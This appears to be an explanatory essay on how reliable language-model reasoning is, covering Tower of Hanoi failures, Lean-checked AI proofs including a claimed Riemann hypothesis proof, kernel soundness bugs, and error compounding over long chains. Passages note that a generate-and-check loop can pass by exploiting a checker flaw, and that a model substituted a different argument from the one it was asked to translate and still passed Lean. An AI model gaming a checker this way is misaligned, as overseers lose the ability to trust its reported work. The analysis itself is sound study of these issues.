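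In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 disks but defended the rest. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and with ten, within the first 100. A decision to cut the list of moves short can explain a missing ending, but not an illegal move near the beginning. The researchers also had R1 always choose the most probable token, to test whether random sampling was causing the mistakes, and its accuracy still collapsed.

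The objection that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible was correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The boat held three in the larger puzzles, so six or more pairs could not cross, and the original paper had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases. They pointed out that the models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, where a short solution exists. Neither the output limit nor the impossible cases explain that result.

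Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, but Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy firmly. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compared the test to an exam where students integrate by hand because the teacher, who already has the answer, wants to see whether they can do the work.

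The two sides were measuring different abilities. A model that writes the right program can state the algorithm, but the interpreter executes it. Getting lost at move 40 shows that a model cannot reliably execute the algorithm in its own text, even with the instructions in front of it. People who know long division also make mistakes on very long numbers, so these failures do not prove that the models understood nothing. They do show that these chains were not a reliable way to run an algorithm, although the theorems about transformers imply that they would be with suitable weights.

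Later models can solve harder problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several on nine kinds of problem at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro reached the highest levels before failing, followed by Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed within the first three levels of the more demanding tasks. Models reached some of their highest levels on the Tower of Hanoi and failed sooner on satisfiability and Checker Jumping. Other researchers have since used separate model calls for each move to complete a tower that takes more than a million moves.

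*LEAD* (2026) requires a model to write the position of every disk after each move, which lets researchers tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks. The original experiment asked only for the moves.

Effort also still levels off in some models. In the Prolog experiment, only the Qwen3.5 models kept writing longer chains as the proofs got deeper.

### People are sensitive to content too

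Mirzadeh and colleagues remark that the results of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change, but they tested no children. Psychologists have long known that adults' logical reasoning depends on what the problem is about.

The standard example is a task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right. Most people do much better on a logically identical version in which the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, and the cards show beer, cola, an adult's age and a child's age.

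People are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds acceptable to many people. "All veks are loms, and tarps are loms, so tarps are veks" has the same form, but its flaw is easier to see. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, like people, reason more accurately when the content supports the logical answer.

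So if sensitivity to content ruled out reasoning, most people would not count as reasoning either. People and models may still make these mistakes for different reasons, and a person who fails Wason's task can often see the error once someone explains it. People can also guard against such mistakes by writing the problem in symbols and applying the rules without regard to what the symbols mean. A model can do the same by writing a program or a formal proof and having another program run or check it.

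## What changes when a proof checker tests the output?

An invalid step in an ordinary chain of thought can lead to a wrong answer without anyone noticing. If a model instead writes its argument as a formal proof, a program such as Lean can find the invalid step and reject the proof, and the model can then try again.

### Generate and check

Computer scientists call this arrangement generate-and-check. The generator, here a language model, proposes proofs and may often be wrong. The checker decides which ones to accept. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe how such a system produces a Lean proof:

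1. Someone supplies a theorem written in Lean, perhaps with a proof in English as a guide.
2. The model writes a Lean proof of the theorem.
3. Lean checks the proof.
4. If Lean rejects it, the model revises it and Lean checks it again. If Lean accepts it, the system outputs the proof and stops.

This loop outputs a proof only if the checker accepts it, and a sound checker accepts only valid proofs. The system as a whole is therefore sound no matter how unreliable the model is, though a model that makes more mistakes takes longer to find a proof.

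The system is not complete, because the model may never find a proof that exists. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being a valid proof, the probability of finding at least one in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has probability p = 0.01 of producing a valid proof, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500, but if p = 0, it stays at zero. A person who sees only failures cannot tell whether the statement is false, the model is incapable of proving it, or the next attempt will succeed. A designer could restore completeness by also running a program that tries every possible proof in order of length, but for a hard theorem that program would take far too long to be useful.

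Sampling more attempts from a model helps more when a proof checker tests them than when a majority vote picks the answer. If most attempts agree on the same wrong answer, the vote picks it no matter how many attempts the model makes, but a checker can identify a valid proof even if only one attempt produces it.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to write for proof checking to be practical in advanced mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people needed about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack balls. In 2026, Anthropic's models wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The line counts exaggerate the difference, since generated proofs can be wordy. People later cut a generated proof on sphere packing in 24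 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Both of those theorems already had proofs that people could read. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, had none. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to values of s for which the sum itself makes no sense. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero is a complex number with real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

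On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It is a Lean library of about 17 million lines, nearly seven times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. There is no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

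The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They organized their checks around four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
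| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed that it does |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

A person has to check that a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because Lean cannot. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed but would reject every attempted proof, which would expose the error. An error that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the statement covered only exponents divisible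 by 4, Lean would accept a proof, but the proof would establish only a case that Fermat settled in the seventeenth century.

The Riemann hypothesis takes only a line or two to state in Lean, given Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The formal statement was also written before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit what Claude was able to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement became part of Mathlib.

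The statements of other theorems are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. A wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove, so this argument is less circular than it sounds.

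Compiling a large proof can be difficult in practice. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since generated code could in theory delete his files.

Code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add their own axioms, and a large library could quietly redefine a key term. To rule this out, the community put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and had two programs compare it with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that the proof uses only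 Lean's three standard axioms and that the compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

**Bugs in the kernel.** Even when a proof checker's rules are sound, a bug in its kernel, the program that applies them, can let it accept an invalid proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, and his colleagues released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

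Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the false proof, because of a different bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but the check had used an older copy. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still add protection if people keep them up to date. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) is less impressed, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. That fairly describes the record, but kernels have missed few errors, so independent checkers have had few to catch.

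The Collatz episode shows a weakness specific to generate-and-check. The loop stops when the checker accepts an output, so a generator that makes enough attempts will sometimes find a flaw in the checker before it finds a proof. A person writing a proof by hand is unlikely to stumble on such a flaw, but a model making thousands of attempts is more likely to, whether or not it is searching for one.

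In October, Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Relying on the old kernel to certify the new one is somewhat circular. The proof also does not cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so the developers made a Rust version, which is unlikely to share those bugs.

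For the Riemann proof to be wrong, several checkers written by different people would all have to have flaws that happen to let the same 17 million lines pass. Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for months. Nanoda checked all of it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three, although both used dozens of processor threads.

### A proof that nobody can read

None of Buzzard's questions is about why the theorem is true. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations for an idealized fluid came first, with a readable paper as well as a Lean version. A proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction, came second because its strategy was clear but its paper still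 needed work. The Riemann proof came last. After a very early look, Tao thought it drew on much of modern number theory and geometry.

Torres reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page attempt on the same problem that week. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and a second expert had already spent months going through it. Some eight hours after the first post, Vakil wrote that readers using AI models had found problems in the draft. Mathematicians could follow Masullo's argument, but after months they had checked only part of it. Alpöge's proof, by contrast, was known to be correct after a day, but mathematicians will need years to understand it.

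A Lean certificate establishes that each step in the final proof is valid. It does not show which ideas Claude tried and abandoned, what it wrote in its chains of thought, or how many of those chains were nonsense.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about one problem in eleven. Because the model lacks completeness, nobody learned from the other ten whether the conjecture was false or merely too hard for the model.

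Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all of the math results from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

Buzzard estimates that around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never promised more than some Lean code to go with each paper, and Buzzard suspects that it released the papers before all the formal proofs were ready. He adds that, as of mid-November, nobody had systematically run the checks for his other questions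 on many of these papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

The rest of the manuscripts had no formal proof, and OpenAI warned that they might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Within a day, it withdrew three, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Five weeks later, Buzzard still counted three retractions.

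It is tempting to divide 3 by 722 and conclude that the model is wrong 0.4% of the time. But withdrawals count only the errors that somebody has found, and most of the papers are long, specialized and new. Around 400 had no Lean code. Let e be the share of these with a serious error, and d the probability that readers have already found such an error. The expected number of withdrawals is then

400 × e × d

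Three withdrawals suggest that e × d is about 0.0075. The error rate would be 0.75% if readers had found every serious error, and 15% if they had found one in twenty. We cannot tell which case is right from the number of withdrawals alone. Three withdrawals are also very few to estimate from, particularly when all three trace back to one mistake. Readers probably started with the most famous problems, so the papers they have examined are not a random sample.

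A Lean proof avoids this difficulty for the statement it covers, because the check examines every step, including those that no reader has reached.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A paper that comes with Lean code contains two arguments, one in English and one in Lean. It is natural to assume that they are the same argument and that checking one also checks the other. Bastounis and colleagues show that this can be wrong. One of their examples is the claim that

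x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

They wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the same argument in Lean. It returned a proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The Lean proof is valid and the theorem is true, but the argument they supplied is still wrong.

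The loop described earlier makes this likely because it tests only whether Lean accepts the result. A model that repairs an error or substitutes an easier argument can pass as well as one that translates faithfully. If the English proof is wrong, a faithful translation cannot pass.

Bastounis and colleagues looked for the same thing in a proof that OpenAI had announced in September. It concerns the Navier-Stokes equations with an external force on the fluid, and shows that a smooth flow can become infinitely violent in a finite time. One lemma in the paper concerns a function N⁻¹F, obtained from another function F by undoing a certain kind of differentiation. If ‖F‖ₖ is the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order k, the two versions are

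Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative. The difference comes from the proofs, which add up two different infinite series. Elsewhere, a bound on the effect of pressure differs in both its formula and the method behind it, and neither version of the bound obviously implies the other.

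These mismatches do not threaten the main theorem, since Lean checked its own full chain of lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming an error in the paper. But the mismatches matter to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in other work, because the four-derivative version has no formal proof, even though the paper comes with a repository that OpenAI describes as a formalization of its results.

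They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This limits any method that must handle every possible text, but translating a particular paper may still be possible, just as programs can prove many theorems even though first-order logic is undecidable. Finding mismatches may be fairly easy. GPT-6 Astra pointed out both discrepancies in the Navier-Stokes proof in just over three minutes each, although Bastounis and colleagues describe confirming them by hand as slow and delicate.

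The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem departs from its sources too. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare parts of the proof with the original papers and a second agent challenge its report. The Lean code followed the same broad strategy, but it proved some intermediate results only for the special curves needed for the theorem. Asher found no mathematical error in either version. Torres points out that the Riemann proof cannot have this problem because there is no written version for it to differ from.

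The gap between the two texts resembles the gap between a chain of thought and the computation behind it. In both cases, a reader sees a plausible argument next to a correct result and assumes that the argument produced the result. A mismatch is easier to establish for formal proofs because readers can inspect both texts.

### Guessing and searching

On one reading of these cases, the model only guesses rather than reasons, and all the reliability comes from the checker, which rejects the wrong guesses. Without Lean, nobody would have trusted 17 million lines of generated text. This reading fits Kambhampati's advice to verify a model's answers and ignore its chains of thought, and his hypothesis that models do something close to retrieval.

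On the other reading, the search for a proof is itself reasoning, because blind guessing has almost no chance of finding one. Almost none of the roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens prove anything, so a system that finds a proof after thousands or billions of attempts must be concentrating on promising candidates. The checker cannot select these candidates, since it only tests the texts it is given.

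These odds rule out blind guessing, but hardly anyone believes that models guess blindly. A defender of the retrieval hypothesis would say that a model proposes steps that resemble those in its training data, and that some of them fit. There was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to retrieve, so Claude and Alpöge at least combined known pieces in a new way. People can still disagree about what this shows, because mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques.

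A checker can also help a model find a proof. Suppose a proof consists of 100 lemmas, and a model gets each one right half the time. The probability of getting them all right in one attempt is about 1 in 10³⁰. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the model retries only those that fail, it needs about 200 lemma attempts in total, so part of the credit for finding the proof belongs to the checker. But a person or another program must first choose 100 lemmas that together imply the theorem, because Lean does not choose them.

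Alpöge may have contributed some of the reasoning in the Riemann case. Torres cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's results. The Riemann proof has the strongest certificate, but this guidance makes it weak evidence of what a model can do unaided. OpenAI's release is better evidence because the search had almost no human guidance, but fewer than half of its papers have any formal backing.

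Those papers also help show whether the reliability comes entirely from the checker. OpenAI said it would add formal proofs as it obtained them, so in at least some cases the model had written its argument before Lean had accepted a proof. If Lean then confirms the theorem, the model had already reached a true conclusion without Lean's help. This doesn't show that the written argument was right, because the translation into Lean may have corrected its errors. The papers that never get a formal proof are more informative, because most of them should turn out to be wrong if the model only guesses. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), all experts on Lean, judge that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Their judgment counts against the view that the model only guesses, but it is not a measured error rate.

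Outsiders have little evidence about how the model searched for its proofs. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and nobody outside the company can run the model. A reader cannot tell from the proofs alone whether the model worked from the premises towards its lemmas or tried hundreds of partly memorized techniques until one fitted.

Like a language model paired with Lean, a resolution program combines a sound rule with a strategy for choosing clauses, which may be only a crude rule of thumb. Researchers call this combination automated reasoning without asking whether the strategy reasons on its own. By that standard, the model and Lean together also reason, and the comparison does not show that the checker alone reasons. However, a resolution program can write only valid lines, whereas a model can write anything, and its invalid lines are removed only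 if something checks them.

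## What would show that unchecked chains are as reliable as an algorithm?

People usually read a chain of thought without running it through a proof checker. If the answer depends on every step, a longer chain has more places where a mistake could make the answer wrong. A sound deduction program does not have this weakness, because its thousandth step is as certain as its first. Showing that unchecked chains are equally reliable would require evidence that the model makes no mistakes or always corrects them.

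### Whether errors compound

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, called language models that write one token after another "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the response outside the set of correct answers. If this risk is the same and independent for every token, and the response can never get back into the set, then a response of n tokens is correct with probability

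(1 − e)ⁿ

The same formula applies to steps. With a 1% chance of error per step, a chain of 1,000 steps has no errors about 4 times in 100,000. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun repeated the claim in September 2025.

The arithmetic is right, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in trained systems are independent and impossible to recover from.

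If errors are not independent, an average error rate of 1% can mean very different outcomes. The errors might all occur in one run out of a hundred, leaving the other 99 with none. Or they might all occur on one kind of step that the model always gets wrong, so that every run with such a step fails.

The assumption that models cannot recover is false for many tasks. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, reasoning models usually reached the right answer after someone inserted an error, though only on problems they could already solve. If a model repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

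(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If a model makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 99% of those errors, a 1,000-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time, and a 100,000-step chain succeeds about 0.005% of the time. Repairing a constant share of errors lets a model go further before it fails, but the success rate still falls toward zero as chains get longer.

In some tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi, the answer is the list of steps itself, so a model cannot correct an illegal move once it has written it in its final answer.

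### Long sums and earlier mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how error rates change over a long task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to add their values to a running total. If "river" is worth 12 and "stone" is worth −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7. The task required no planning or factual recall, and a program generated new lists for the test, so no model could have memorized the answers.

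The first experiments used one word per turn and had the models give each total without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its success rate would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

The error rate rose as the task went on instead of staying constant, so these models did worse than LeCun's formula would predict from their first turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also became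 less accurate when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models trained to write a chain of thought did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their chains did not refer to those answers. The researchers had also removed the chains from earlier turns, so the experiment does not show how the models would respond to errors within a chain they were still writing.

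Another experiment gave models all the words at once and measured the largest number each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even the large models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, the results with a chain of thought imply the following error rates.

| Model | Words added | Implied error rate per word |
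|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. Sinha and colleagues emphasize how much a small improvement can achieve. If p is the accuracy per step, a model completes a task of length H with probability s when

H ≈ ln s / ln p

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases the length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. But at GPT-5's implied error rate, a sum of 100,000 words would still be correct only about 4 times in 100,000, while a short program could add them all without error.

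### Voting on each step

Error correction can make a system much more reliable than its parts. Suppose a system asks the model three times for each step and takes the majority answer. If errors are independent and occur 1% of the time, at least two of the three answers are right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

A chain of 1,000 such steps succeeds about 74% of the time, compared with 4 times in 100,000 without voting. With five votes per step, it succeeds 99% of the time. Voting among three finished chains instead would hardly help, because nearly every chain would contain an error.

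Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

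For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each sample is right with probability p and all the wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The lead makes a very large difference when errors are independent and occur in one sample in a thousand, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues observed for short answers.

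| Lead required | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | About 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only a few more votes per step. This works because each call covers one move. If each call returned a long series of moves, two calls would seldom agree on the whole series, and the number of votes needed would grow exponentially with its length.

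The system also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In one discarded answer, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. About 90% of very long answers were correct, so length is a weak sign of error, but replacing an answer takes only one more call.

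The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, but its errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. The number was much higher until the researchers discarded badly formatted answers. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. Each peg's disks were listed from bottom to top, and one peg's list was 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In several answers, the model mistook 14 for the top disk instead of 2, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. The right answer eventually won because the model still gave it more often than any other.

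### When the same error wins the vote

Voting on each step, like voting on final answers, fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose a model gets a step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

*LEAD* reports that this happens in Checker Jumping, the puzzle in which two rows of checkers change places. Most moves were easy for the models, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more checkers on each side. With 12 on each side, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, but o4-mini never solved it when asked for one move at a time. Adding voting, a combination that had worked for a million moves of another puzzle, raised its success rate to just 16%.

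A different kind of vote raised the rate to 56%. When the first answers disagreed, the system had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and counted each prediction as a vote for the current move it implied. Looking ahead can reveal that a move causes problems later. Which moves were hard also differed between models, so a vote among several models might help.

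### How much of the algorithm people supplied

The prompt in the million-move experiment gave the model a complete algorithm for the puzzle, which was to alternate between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move. The researchers also decided how to split the task, and an ordinary program passed the position from one call to the next, counted votes, discarded suspicious answers and stopped the run at the end. The model only had to apply a rule written in English to one position at a time.

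Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which includes finding a strategy, from execution, and say they tested only execution. They also report that models most often produce this same strategy when given none, so a model could probably have supplied the rule. But no model supplied the splitting and voting that made the result reliable.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to break up multiplication problems itself and combine the partial results, with a vote at each stage. The system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model chose the subproblems, but people designed the procedure for splitting, voting and recombining. This is better evidence that a model can organize a computation, although the problems are far shorter.

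The million-move run therefore shows that people can build a reliable system out of unreliable model calls by putting a program around them. An unchecked chain of thought has no such program, so the model itself chooses the steps, carries the results forward and decides when to stop.

### What testing can show

Suppose a model answers n test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is e and the questions are independent, the chance of such a perfect score is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

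e ≈ 3/n

After 300 correct answers in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to one in a million, the tester needs three million correct answers in a row.

For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives an error rate of at most about three in a million for each voted move, if the moves count as independent tests. At that upper limit, a second attempt at the whole puzzle would succeed only 5% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues' theory predicts a much better success rate, but it relies on assumptions about independence that their data partly contradict. Several additional complete runs would be better evidence.

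The bound also fails if people choose which results to report. If a company tests 20 models that each have a 5% chance of a perfect score, it should expect one perfect score by luck.

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose that one question in 10,000 has some feature that always makes the model answer wrongly. A test of 300 questions will include no such question 97% of the time, and even if it includes one, the average error rate could still be tiny. But a user whose questions all have that feature would never get a right answer. This is the difference between an average-case guarantee, which limits how often errors occur across a distribution of inputs, and a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every input.

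Robinson's soundness proof is a worst-case guarantee, so it covers unusual questions too. If a program that implements the rules has a bug, people can look for it by comparing the code with the rules, which are known to be sound. There are usually no such rules to compare a language model with when it generates a chain of thought.

### Evidence that would go further

Testing can still provide much stronger evidence than a single accuracy score.

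If a model runs an algorithm, its accuracy should not fall as problems get longer, given enough tokens. A constant error rate per step is not enough, because the chance of at least one error still grows with the number of steps. The million-move system's error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the researchers added disks, and voting reduced it. Unchecked chains from current models do not pass this test. GPT-5.5 on the Prolog questions and GPT-5.6 Sol on other artificial problems both became much less accurate as depth increased.

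A deterministic program gives the same answer every time. If a model gives different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so repeated runs can expose errors even when nobody knows the right answer. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times, so comparing the runs would have revealed every error. But agreement does not prove that an answer is right, as the hard moves in Checker Jumping show. A program that always picks the most probable token can also repeat the same mistake on every run.

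Programs can already generate tests that keep a problem's logic and change only its names, order or irrelevant details. Current models pass some of these tests when the problems are short, but long irrelevant passages still caused errors in the open-weight models in the Prolog experiment.

One sign would be that the model declines to answer when it cannot work out the answer. A deduction program that runs out of time reports that it has found no proof instead of guessing. A model that answered only 80% of questions but got all of those right would be more useful in many settings than one that answered everything with 95% accuracy. On the deepest Prolog questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro declared nearly every provable statement unprovable instead of abstaining.

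One way to decide when to abstain is to have a second model question the first and reject doubtful answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests whether this separates reliable answers from unreliable ones, but offers no formal guarantee, because the second model may miss a flaw or reject a sound argument when the subject is near the limit of its ability. Human readers have a similar problem. According to *Trust but Verify*, the guarantees Zhang and Sedoc proved for people who question a language model assume that those people can confirm good answers and find errors before they get tired.

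### Models that prove each answer

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to convince a separate program, called a verifier, that each of its answers is right. This is an interactive proof. The verifier may ask the model questions over several rounds before it accepts or rejects, and people design it by hand and prove two things about it:

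- Completeness: for every input, some prover can convince the verifier of the right answer.
- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with a probability above some small number s.

Both are worst-case guarantees, and soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The model has only an average-case guarantee. If the verifier accepts the model's answers with probability β on inputs from some distribution, the model is right with probability at least β − s on that distribution. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the verifier in this system checks each answer when the model is in use, whereas most related work uses verifiers only to train models.

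Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. Suppose the model says that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6. As a proof, it gives the numbers 3 and −2, because

3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6

The verifier confirms that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model wrongly answered 3, the verifier would reject every proof, because every whole-number combination of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6.

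They trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

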